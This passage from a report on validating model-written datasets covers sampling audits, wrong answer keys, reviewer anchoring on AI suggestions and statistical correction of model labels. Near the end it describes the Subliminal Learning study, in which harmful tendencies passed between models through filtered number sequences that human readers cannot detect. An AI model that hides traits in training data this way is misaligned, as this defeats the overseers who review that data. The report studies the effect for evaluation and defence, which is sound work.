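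(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.04 and n = 500, the interval runs from 2.6% to 6.1%, or between about 1,300 and 3,050 wrong labels in the whole dataset. Its width depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, unless the sample is a large part of it, so the same 500 checks would be about as informative for five million messages. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many checks.

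A dataset can contain wrong labels even if experts find none in a sample. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 messages would have no wrong labels 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding no errors in a sample of 300 therefore sets an upper limit of about 1% on the dataset's error rate, at the usual 95% confidence level. For error-free samples of 30 or more, this limit is approximately three divided by the sample size.

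| Items checked, with no errors found | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An audit estimates the error rate but does not fix labels outside the sample. The company's expert can correct the 20 wrong labels in the sample, but at the same rate another 1,980 remain in the 49,500 messages that nobody checked. The audit is worth paying for only if its result can change what the company does next, such as relabelling a category or checking every message. The estimate also assumes that the expert notices every error. If the expert misses one error in five, the sample contains 25 errors instead of the 20 found, and the true rate is 5% rather than 4%.

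Huynh, Dao and colleagues (2026) did an audit of about this size in *VietMed-MCQ*. They had Llama 3.1 70B write multiple-choice questions from textbooks of traditional Vietnamese medicine. A second model answered each question using the source passage, without access to the recorded answer, and a program checked that the quoted evidence appeared in the passage. Of 3,459 questions, 3,190 passed. One medical expert and four students then each judged 500 of them. They accepted 471 questions (94.2%), wanted minor revisions to 21 and flagged eight for possible substantive problems.

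Those eight are 1.6% of the sample, with an interval from 0.8% to 3.1%, so the full set probably contains between 26 and 100 questions with such problems. Huynh and colleagues used the audit only to measure the problems and removed nothing, so the eight are still in the dataset. Acceptance required three of five votes, so the students could outvote the only expert. Their close agreement (a kappa of 0.82) doesn't show whether they were right on points that only the expert would know.

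The correct answers in the dataset are also unevenly spread across the options, which a reviewer could not detect by reading questions one at a time. Option B is correct in 50.3% of the questions and option D in 7.2%, so someone who always chose B would score twice what random guessing should. Huynh and colleagues found this by counting, and they shuffle the options whenever they test a model. Counts of this kind take almost no effort and should be part of every review.

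A much smaller audit accompanies *MedMosaic* (Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models understand medical recordings such as coughs, heartbeats and consultations. Gemini 3 Flash wrote its 46,701 question-and-answer pairs. Two healthcare professionals reviewed 145 of them, with only one reviewer for each pair. They accepted 72.4% unchanged, asked for minor revisions to 22.8% and rejected 4.8%, for faults such as a second option that was also partly correct.

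The two professionals rejected 7 of the 145 pairs they checked. The 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate is 2.4% to 9.6%, or about 1,100 to 4,500 pairs in the whole dataset. Because only one of them read each pair, nobody can tell whether they were equally strict. The sample is also too small to judge the dataset's ten question categories separately, since each category got about 15 checks on average.

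Both of these samples were stratified: the researchers made sure to include every difficulty level or category. This is sensible when some groups are rare, but if the sample has different proportions from the dataset, each group's error rate has to be weighted by its share of the dataset. Suppose the telephone company checks 250 ordinary messages and 250 legal threats, and finds 2% and 20% of the labels wrong. The error rate in the sample is 11%. If threats make up only 1% of all messages, the rate for the dataset is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 2.2%.

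### Reading every item

Only a review of every item can remove errors throughout a dataset. The largest such review in this report is from *SafeMed-R1*, in which Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) prepared Chinese medical exam questions with step-by-step explanations as training data. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties scored the question-explanation pairs from 0 to 2 on medical accuracy, structure of the reasoning, completeness, terminology and clinical value, and revised or flagged the faulty ones. The researchers also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, answer each question up to five times, and sent the 6.4% of questions it failed every time to an expert panel.

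Ding and colleagues started with 362,130 pairs and kept 311,088, each approved by at least two licensed clinicians. They report that 81% needed no edits, 16% needed revision and 3% were removed. They describe these as shares of the retained pairs, but the retained pairs cannot include any that were removed. The percentages fit another total in the paper, 320,710, because 97% of that number is 311,088. About 41,000 pairs had apparently been dropped before the total reached 320,710.

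A review on this scale leaves little time for each item. Each of the 311,088 pairs needed two approvals, so the 160 physicians averaged about 3,900 approvals each. Over two months, that is roughly 90 per working day, or five minutes per approval if the physicians did nothing else for eight hours a day. Five minutes may be enough to notice a wrong drug, but it is little time to work through a difficult case. Nearly half of the reviewers (47%) were first- or second-year residents.

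The scores also call for caution. About 94% of the pairs got the middle mark for the structure of their reasoning, and about 95% got it for completeness. Ding and colleagues conclude that structure and completeness are the dataset's main weaknesses, but busy reviewers may have used the middle mark as a default. Having senior specialists with plenty of time rescore a few hundred pairs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

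In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians reviewed each item and a third settled some of their disagreements. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient to hospital, with answers drawn from the patient's earlier notes. Fifteen physicians with access to the complete patient record then reviewed 750 entries against 14 criteria. Seventy-five reviews were incomplete, which left 675 entries, and 508 of those reached the final test set.

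The physicians judged 84% of the 675 questions clinically relevant and 73% naturally phrased, and rewrote awkward ones where they could. They judged 92% of the answers consistent with the record and 90% complete. Many of the rejected entries were therefore probably questions no doctor would ask, rather than questions with false answers, and a program that compared answers with the notes would have kept them.

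The third physician settled disagreements about relevance and phrasing, but not about the answers. An answer stayed if at least one of its two reviewers found nothing missing, invented or irrelevant in it. The two reviewers had disagreed about whether 116 answers were complete and whether 41 were consistent with the record. Cahoon and colleagues read 50 of the disputed entries and concluded that most disputes were about how much detail to include and had little bearing on treatment. That is plausible for the disputes about completeness, but disputes about consistency with the record sound more serious.

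When two reviewers judge each item, the rule for combining their verdicts greatly affects how many items are kept. If each reviewer passes 90% of items and their decisions are independent, 81% of items pass both reviewers and 99% pass at least one. Requiring both to approve loses more good items than requiring only one, but it also keeps fewer bad ones. Losing good items is usually less harmful than keeping bad ones, because a model can easily write replacements.

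Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used the stricter rule. They wanted clinical dilemmas in which two medically reasonable recommendations favour different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes and preventing harm. A model drafted the cases, and model-run checks refined them. One physician could then approve, edit or reject each case, and a second approved or rejected it without knowing the first's verdict.

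The physicians rejected 60 of the 110 candidate cases. They edited 24 of the 50 they kept, and in the edited case descriptions they typically changed 42% of the words, which is closer to rewriting than correcting. In 18 of the 50 cases, they revised the labels showing which values each option promotes or violates.

Even then, the labels were partly a matter of opinion. Eight other physicians later relabelled the same 50 cases, with two or three physicians per case. They agreed with each other on 59% of the labels and with the published labels on 70%. Most of the disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all, and 17% were about the direction of the effect.

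### Why these rates do not form a ranking

It is tempting to line up the results and conclude that the dataset with the highest acceptance rate is the best.

| Study | Use of the data | What the experts saw | Readers per item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | Training | Prompts, 3 samples per template | Panel of 4 | 4 changes to the prompts |
| Ding and colleagues | Training | 362,130 candidates | At least 2 for retained pairs | 86% kept |
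| Huynh and colleagues | Testing | 500 of 3,190 | 5, of whom 4 students | 94.2% accepted, none removed |
| Rajgarhia and colleagues | Testing | 145 of 46,701 | 1 | 72.4% accepted unchanged |
| Cahoon and colleagues | Testing | 675 with full reviews | 2, and a third for some disputes | 75% kept |
| Chandak and colleagues | Testing | 110 candidates | 2 | 45% kept, about half of them edited |

An acceptance rate describes the items reviewers were given, so it doesn't describe the published data if rejected items were removed. Chandak and colleagues have the lowest rate in the table, but two physicians have approved each of their 50 cases. In the dataset with the highest rate, reviewers have read only 500 of the 3,190 questions.

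The share of items that pass review also depends on which items are counted. Before the review, Huynh and colleagues discarded the questions on which two models disagreed, so their reviewers saw an easier set. In the study by Ding and colleagues, 81% of 320,710 pairs needed no edits, but those pairs are only 72% of the original 362,130.

Reviewers also mean different things by "accept". If minor revisions count as acceptance, the rate becomes 98.4% for Huynh and colleagues and 95.2% for Rajgarhia and colleagues, and the gap between them shrinks from 22 points to three. Much of the original gap may therefore come from how readily the reviewers asked for small changes in wording. A high rejection rate may also only reflect a demanding task, because a genuine ethical dilemma is much harder to write than a question with a single textbook answer.

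Huynh and colleagues compare their 94.2% approval rate with those of six other medical datasets and conclude that theirs is the highest among the generated datasets. But the rates come from different reviewers applying different standards. For a fair comparison, the same experts would have to judge random items from all the datasets, mixed together, without knowing which dataset each item came from.

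### When the answer key is wrong

Errors do more damage in a test set than in a training set. A student model trained on many examples can average out random label errors, as the algebra for the telephone company's complaints showed, and a good test will reveal any errors it does learn. But no later step checks the test itself, so if its answer key is wrong, the people who use it draw the wrong conclusion and have no reason to doubt it.

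Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 5% of them. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly will miss about 28 of the 950 questions with a correct key. It will also be marked wrong on nearly all of the other 50, mostly for giving the right answer. Its recorded score is about 92%, and about 50 of its 78 recorded misses come from errors in the key. A developer who studied those misses to improve the model would spend most of the time on questions the model had answered correctly.

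The same key does less harm to the results of a weak model, because the model's own mistakes outnumber those of the key.

| Model's true accuracy | Misses where the key is right | Misses where the key is wrong | Share of misses due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 285 | 50 | 15% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 97% | 28 | 50 | 64% |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 84% |

The table assumes that a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. In that case, errors in the key lower every score but don't change the models' ranking. The ranking can change if a model shares the key's mistakes. A model that answers all 950 good questions correctly and repeats all 50 errors in the key would score 100%, although its true accuracy is 95%, and would rank above the model that is right 97% of the time. This is a danger when a language model wrote the key, because models often make the same mistakes, especially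 models from the same company.

Rajgarhia and colleagues, for example, use Gemini 3 Flash's answers as the answer key for the medical recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 13 models they tested, with 68.1%. It may well be the best at the task, since it also led on most kinds of question. But its relationship to Gemini 3 Flash could also explain part of its lead. Experts could test this by answering a few hundred of the questions on which the leading models differ.

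Rajgarhia and colleagues also take the low scores as evidence that a model can write difficult, clinically sound tests. Low scores alone can't establish this, because wrong answer keys and questions with two good answers also lower scores. Their audit suggests that such faults are too rare to explain most of the misses, but the evidence for this comes entirely from the 145 pairs that people read.

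An answer key can also be too narrow. Cahoon and colleagues had their generator produce other readings of 100 of their hospital questions, with an answer for each reading. Four physicians confirmed at least one further valid reading for 87 of the questions. The researchers then scored each model's reply against whichever valid answer fitted it best. The share of the expected facts that appeared in the replies rose by 12 percentage points on average. Part of that rise is automatic, because the best of several scores can't be lower than the first. But the rise does mean that some replies had scored lower under the original key because they answered a different sensible reading of the question.

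Cahoon and colleagues also argue that once clinicians have validated the generator, new versions of the test don't need their review. One model, Qwen 3.5 27B, recovered 73% of the expected facts on the 508 approved questions and 73% on all 675. On 1,000 new questions, from patients admitted in 2026, it recovered 70%. These scores are good evidence that the unreviewed questions are about as difficult as the approved ones, but weak evidence that they are as good, because the questions the clinicians rejected were evidently about as hard as those they kept. If roughly a quarter of the new questions would also fail a review, the average score would not reveal it. A small audit of each new version would detect the problem at a fraction of the original cost.

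In 2022, Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* along with Anthropic's Advanced AI Risk dataset, which contains about 24,500 questions for probing the behaviour of AI systems. The appeal of model-written questions was speed, and the hope that they would cover situations people had not thought of. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a later analysis of that dataset, reports various problems that may make results unreliable. It estimates that 45% of the safety benchmarks in one public database contain model-written items, and warns that poorly validated ones could lead people to release unsafe systems with too much confidence.

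### Solving the problem first

A reviewer who reads a question together with its recorded answer may follow the argument and accept it without checking it. To avoid this, the expert can solve the problem before looking at the recorded answer. If the two answers differ, the expert works out which is wrong.

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues reviewed generated exam problems in this way in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (May 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote multiple-choice problems from textbooks on machine learning and finance. For each one, it laid out the steps of a solution and then wrote a question to fit them. Claude Opus 4.6 checked that each step was valid and that the steps led to the recorded answer, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. The 1,854 finished problems cost about $515.

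A PhD graduate in machine learning and a PhD student in finance then solved two samples of problems for each subject. The first was a random tenth of the problems. The second came from problems that at least one of the two strongest models had apparently got wrong, because when a strong model disagrees with the answer key, the model may be right.

| Subject | Problems in the set | Wrong keys, random sample | Wrong keys, problems a strong model missed |
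|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 970 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 15 |
| Corporate finance | 685 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 47 |
| Personal finance | 199 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 26 |

The work took 118 hours, or about 24 minutes per problem. At that pace, one expert would need more than 740 hours for the whole set, or over four months of full-time work. A second, targeted sample is attractive because it takes much less time. In the example with 1,000 questions and 50 wrong keys, an expert who solved only the 78 questions on which the model was marked wrong would find nearly all the wrong keys in 31 hours, compared with 400 hours to solve every question.

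In the targeted sample here, the key was wrong for only two of the 88 problems that a strong model had missed, so nearly all of the mistakes were the models' own. This is only partly reassuring, because the two models used to select the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had also written and checked the keys and could easily have missed their own errors. A strong model from a third company would have been better at detecting wrong keys.

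The random samples don't have this weakness. Three of their 202 problems have wrong answer keys, a rate of 1.5% with an interval from 0.5% to 4.3%. Islam and colleagues compare their results with published error rates for two datasets written by people: 5% for GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and 6.5% for MMLU, which contains exam questions on a broad range of subjects. The interval for the three subjects combined lies just below both figures. For machine learning alone, the interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, so that set could be no better than the older ones. Finding no errors in 22 personal finance problems would still be compatible with an error rate of 13%.

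Only one expert reviewed each subject, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed. All three errors in the random machine learning sample involved a constant or scaling factor that the model had left out or misapplied when using a theorem. Because the errors share a pattern, the researchers can look for it in the other 870 problems, which is more useful than only correcting the three answer keys.

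Islam and colleagues say that expert validation is still necessary. At a telephone company, reviewers could answer each question before seeing the key without spending much time. An employee who knows the refund rules can answer "How long does a refund take?" in seconds, so the company could have two people answer every question in a test of a few hundred and keep only the questions where both answers match the key.

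### Twelve Icelandic benchmarks

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (March 2026), Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues reviewed samples from 12 benchmarks that developers use to test how well models handle Icelandic. Most of the data was other people's, whereas most of the reviews described so far were by people checking their own. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled every sampled item as valid, flawed (for example in spelling or grammar) or severely flawed, which covered wrong answers and very poor translations. Because the same three people applied the same labels throughout, the rates of flawed items are easier to compare than those in the medical studies.

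The worst results came from benchmarks that a machine had translated from English and nobody had corrected. None of the three reviewers accepted any of the 250 items sampled from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Fewer than 10% of the items in a small sample from MMLU were valid. One science question in another translated test consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. By contrast, the reviewers found no severely flawed items in their sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Icelandic.

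Translations by the same model can vary in quality. Two groups each used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate ARC, a set of American school science questions. The reviewers judged 55% of one version valid and 7% severely flawed, compared with 20% and 37% for the other. The better version still had errors of its own, such as replacing foreign names with Icelandic ones. It credited a method of reducing bacteria in milk to "Louis Guðmundsson" instead of Louis Pasteur.

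Two benchmarks allow a rough test of what human correction adds. Language models wrote the questions and answers in both from Icelandic Wikipedia articles, but people checked and corrected only IcelandicQA. It came out much better than MultiWikiQA, where fewer than half of the sampled items were valid. One MultiWikiQA question asks which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal, although the article is about a philosopher named Salvör Nordal and never mentions a Sigurjón. The difference between the benchmarks is what one would expect if human correction helps, but different models wrote the two sets, which could also have affected their quality.

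Crowd workers rated 150 of MultiWikiQA's Icelandic items for fluency, giving them an average of 2.68 out of 3. They were told to ignore whether a question could be answered. The rating may be accurate, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are right. When a dataset is described as validated by people, it helps to know what those people were asked to judge.

Ingimundarson and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their review. They were looking for flaws, and they knew which benchmarks came from machines, which may have made them harsher on those. They left out two benchmarks that some of them had helped to create. Agreement among the three reviewers was low for some sets, including HellaSwag, where they differed over how bad the items were. They also didn't measure how much the flaws change the ranking of models. A model may still answer a clumsily translated question correctly. The European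 leaderboard that includes HellaSwag and MMLU appears not to publish results for either.

Human involvement did not guarantee good data either. One set of questions written by people pairs a passage about Kim Jong-Un with a question about the capital of Bolivia. The paper on another benchmark, Belebele, reports using only expert translators and no machine translation. Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt this because one Icelandic item translates the correct answer, the country Turkey, as the word for the bird.

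## How a model's suggestions influence the people who check them

In most of these reviews, the experts saw the model's label or answer before deciding whether it was right. People who see a plausible answer first tend to stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. At the telephone company, a reviewer who finds "You charged me for a line I cancelled in March" under billing will probably leave it there, but might also have left it under cancellations if the model had put it there.

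When a reviewer misses a model's errors, they stay in the dataset and inflate the model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model labels 1,000 messages and gets 200 wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong labels, which leaves 100 errors in the dataset. The model's original labels match 900 of the reviewed ones, so scoring the model against the reviewed labels gives an accuracy of 90%. A less careful reviewer would raise the measured accuracy further, and one who changed nothing would raise it to 100%.

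### Crowd workers with suggested labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations to measure how much a model's suggestions change the labels people choose. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. The codebook had 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus", and an excerpt could have several labels or none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

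A control group worked without suggestions. The other annotators saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen for the same excerpt, in one of three forms: a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or labels already highlighted on the form. The researchers also tested the first form with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

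The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds on each New York excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. Part of the increase may come from an extra question asking the assisted groups to rate the suggestions. Those groups felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple check questions about as often as the control group.

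Annotators accepted most of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. A majority chose 81% to 87% of them when they could see the suggestions, compared with 40% without help. Knowing that the labels came from AI made little difference. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose also rose, from 8% without help to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. People who see the same suggestion will agree more often whether or not it is right, so this agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than researchers usually take it to be.

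The table shows how this affected GPT-4's measured performance. The scores are F1, weighted by how common each class is.

| Label | Scored against unassisted labels | Scored against labels made with GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Community organisations: health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Community organisations: trust and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
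| Motivation: basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the whole increase came from the change in the human labels. Llama's average also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the researchers scored it against human labels made with its own suggestions.

The suggestions would also have changed a researcher's conclusions about the conversations. Unassisted annotators found "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest of the personal motivations for vaccination. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19, which tied it for second most common.

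These results don't prove that the suggested labels were wrong. Anyone who has to consider 20 labels for every excerpt will overlook some, and a suggestion can be a useful reminder. The standard for comparison was the majority of unassisted crowd workers, whose agreement on this subjective task was low to moderate. But the score of 0.79 is misleading even if the suggestions were right, because they had shaped the labels used to score the model. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may be easier to influence than people who know the subject.

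### Whether expertise protects

GPT-4's suggestions influenced four policy experts in *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024). The experts labelled paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India with topics from a list of 20. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's labels shown. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without the suggestions and 0.72 with them. The suggestions also saved time for the three experts whose speed the researchers measured, who worked through 225 words a minute with them and 96 without.

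The same experts had first drawn up the list of topics. The two who saw GPT-4's proposals mostly merged or deleted them and ended up with 12 topics, while the two who worked without them produced 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. A reviewer who edits a model's list may not notice that topics are missing from it.

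When a question has a right answer, researchers can plant wrong suggestions and see how many experts follow them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

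AI errors can still mislead people who have been trained to use AI critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73% for the quality of its diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered recommendations.

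Some results are more favourable to experts. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, reports that lay people diagnosed skin conditions about 21% less accurately when given wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. But even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

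*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast-imaging decisions and also found that more training strongly protected against automation bias, but its sample of residents was small.

### Why accuracy can rise anyway

Experts who sometimes follow a model's wrong advice can still be more accurate with the model than without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with citations, when they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The model was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases.

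The gain depended on how often the model was right when it disagreed with the physician. Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 (64%) of the 171 cases where they were initially wrong and the model was right. They gave up the right answer in 17 (35%) of the 48 cases where they were initially right and the model was wrong. If the two totals had been swapped, the same switching rates would have corrected about 31 answers and spoiled about 61. A weaker model could therefore have made the same physicians less accurate.

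*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar effect among pathology experts, who judged whether a measurement on a tissue sample was above or below 25%. They made 560 assessments with AI advice and switched their answer in 67 of them. They corrected 29 wrong judgments and reversed 38 right ones, so by this count the advice did slightly more harm than good. The paper puts the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560). That figure understates how persuasive wrong advice is, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right. Calculated the same way, the rate for the dermatology physicians would be 2% (17 of 736), although wrong advice swayed them in 35% of the cases where it could do harm.

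In a larger pathology trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), diagnoses changed from wrong to right with AI assistance in 477 of 5,264 observations (9.1%). Changes for the worse were less frequent.

Citations can mislead as well as help. The physicians in the dermatology study rated whether each source supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign this support at random, so part of the difference may be because physicians who already found the model's answer convincing read its sources more generously.

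Law students did well with a model's cited recommendations on a task where a quotation can nearly settle the question. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, randomly divided 66 students into two groups and gave them debt collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. The students checked seven legal requirements, such as whether a sworn declaration supported the date of the last payment. The group that saw the model's recommendations, with quotes and tables from the case files, was 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than the other group.

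Students were 78% accurate on the date of the last payment when working alone and 88% accurate with the assistant, which scored 87% by itself. Those with the assistant caught most of its mistakes but followed some that unassisted students had avoided. The students were new to the work, so the study is more informative about this way of presenting evidence than about expertise. Court staff know the work better but have about four minutes per case, while the students had ten.

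Anchoring may also be weaker in some everyday work than in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a chatbot interviewed some patients before they saw a specialist. The physicians' notes for these patients did not differ detectably from the notes for patients who had not used the chatbot. But a comparison of whole sets of notes could easily miss an occasional copied mistake.

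### Labels that people had missed

Hiding all model output from reviewers would also have a drawback, because people overlook a great deal. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) worked on short texts for the language-learning company Duolingo, which needs to know what each sentence implies about its speaker. For example, "My wife is smart" implies an adult. Language experts had labelled about 195,000 texts over a long period. The researchers compared a model's labels with the original ones, chose a subset in which disagreements were about twice as common as agreements, and had one trained annotator per language relabel it under clearer guidelines.

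The old labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes when measured against the new ones, but their recall was often only about 0.5 because the original annotators had missed many texts that needed a label. For example, they missed the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the model had correctly labelled as implying a vegetarian speaker.

The old labels were probably better than their recall of 0.5 suggests. The subset deliberately included many disputed texts, and the new guidelines had changed some definitions, so some of the "misses" may have been correct under the old rules. The model also made mistakes, such as labelling a speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned somebody's mum. The annotators made their own judgments before seeing the model's output, and a senior expert later reviewed selected disagreements. The annotator's label stood when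 the evidence was unclear.

### Four precautions and their costs

The telephone company can also have its reviewers label each message before they see the model's label, then let them reconsider. If it records both answers, it can count how often reviewers changed a label and in which direction. The main drawback is that reviewers have to label every message they check from scratch. Physicians in the dermatology study also judged first and still gave up correct answers, so this order reduces anchoring but doesn't prevent it.

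Whether experts see the model's answer before or after giving their own may matter little if the model is very accurate. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians who used only conventional resources (75%). The AI alone scored close to 90%, so following it did little harm on average. Clinicians who judged first took about a minute longer on cases that lasted over ten minutes, though that difference could also be due to chance.

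The model in that trial also seemed to anchor on the clinicians' answers. Its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when it went first, and in 48% when it already had the clinician's answer. A company that uses a model to check human labels should therefore hide those labels from the model.

A stricter precaution is blind review, in which the reviewer never sees the model's label. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two clinically trained annotators rated 60 replies without seeing language models' ratings of the same replies. Any agreement between the annotators and the models therefore can't come from anchoring on those ratings.

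In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of labelling sentiment and emotion, two annotators first checked 40 texts with the model's labels visible and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. Hiding the labels lowered agreement only slightly but increased the time needed by about 50%, so the researchers showed them again for the remaining 160 texts. With only two annotators, the experiment is too small to establish that anchoring was harmless.

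Blind labelling may take too long for a whole dataset, but it is practical for an audit sample. If labelling a message blind takes 45 seconds and checking a visible label takes 30, an audit of 500 messages takes 6.3 hours blind and 4.2 hours with the labels visible. The two extra hours give the company an error rate that the model's suggestions have not lowered.

The company can also plant known errors, as the researchers did in the trial in Pakistan, to measure how many its reviewers catch. Suppose it adds 50 deliberately mislabeled messages to a batch of 1,000, and the reviewer corrects 35 of those 50, a catch rate of 70%. If the reviewer also corrected 42 of the model's own errors, the model made an estimated 42 ÷ 0.70 = 60 errors in the batch, and about 18 remain uncorrected. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 56% to 81%, so the number remaining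 could be from about 10 to 33.

This calculation is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. A reviewer who catches an obvious error, such as a message about a dropped call labeled "billing", may still miss a cancellation with the same label. Model errors that experts have already found make better test items. Planting errors adds about 5% to the reviewing work, and every planted error must be carefully removed afterwards.

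Finally, the company needs a reference set that people labelled without any help from the model. Worledge and colleagues scored their assistant against labels that three research assistants made from the case files, independently of one another. Schroeder and colleagues could detect the inflation in GPT-4's score only because they had a control group. Building such a set takes a lot of work, because at least two people have to label everything in it from scratch.

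A reference set labeled without the model's suggestions will still contain human omissions like those at Duolingo. The company can keep the original labels and, where the model disagrees with them, have another expert decide without knowing which label came from the model. It can then report the model's score against both the original and the revised labels.

### What careful reading may not reveal

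Reviewers may also look for errors in the wrong places. In *Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), physicians judged whether a human or a machine had written each of a set of real and generated patient records. They attributed 75.0% of the real records to a human, but also 60.7% of the generated ones. With only 112 judgments in all, this difference could be due to chance. The physicians tended to attribute complete, logically ordered records to humans and untidy ones with gaps to machines.

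The physicians also agreed with each other almost perfectly (alpha = 0.93), so they were probably relying on the same mistaken rule. The paper gives their number as four in one place and two in another, and either is too few to represent the profession. Still, a reviewer who expects a model's mistakes to look untidy may approve a well-organised record that contains the wrong dose.

Readers may be unable to see some properties of a dataset even when they look in the right place. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain sequence and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. This training raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. The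 effect generally appeared only when the two models started from the same base model, or very similar ones. That condition holds for an assistant trained on answers from another version of itself, but not for a small BERT classifier trained on GPT-4's labels.

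## Using a small expert sample to correct results from model labels

Often people use labels only to answer a question about the whole dataset. The telephone company may only want to know what share of its messages are complaints, or whether complaints rose after a price change. In that case, it can use expert labels on a random sample to correct the result it gets from the model's labels, as well as to estimate how many of those labels are wrong.

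### A complaint rate of 32% or 26%

Suppose the model labels 10,000 messages and marks 32% of them as complaints. Experts then label 500 of the messages, chosen at random. They say no to 40 messages that the model marked (8%) and yes to 10 that it didn't (2%). On this sample, the model overstated the complaint rate by 6 percentage points, and it probably did about the same on the rest. Counting a complaint as 1 and anything else as 0, the correction is:

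corrected share = average model label on all messages + average of (expert label − model label) on the sample = 32% + (2% − 8%) = 26%

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that wrote the labels, and the intervals get narrower as the model gets more accurate.

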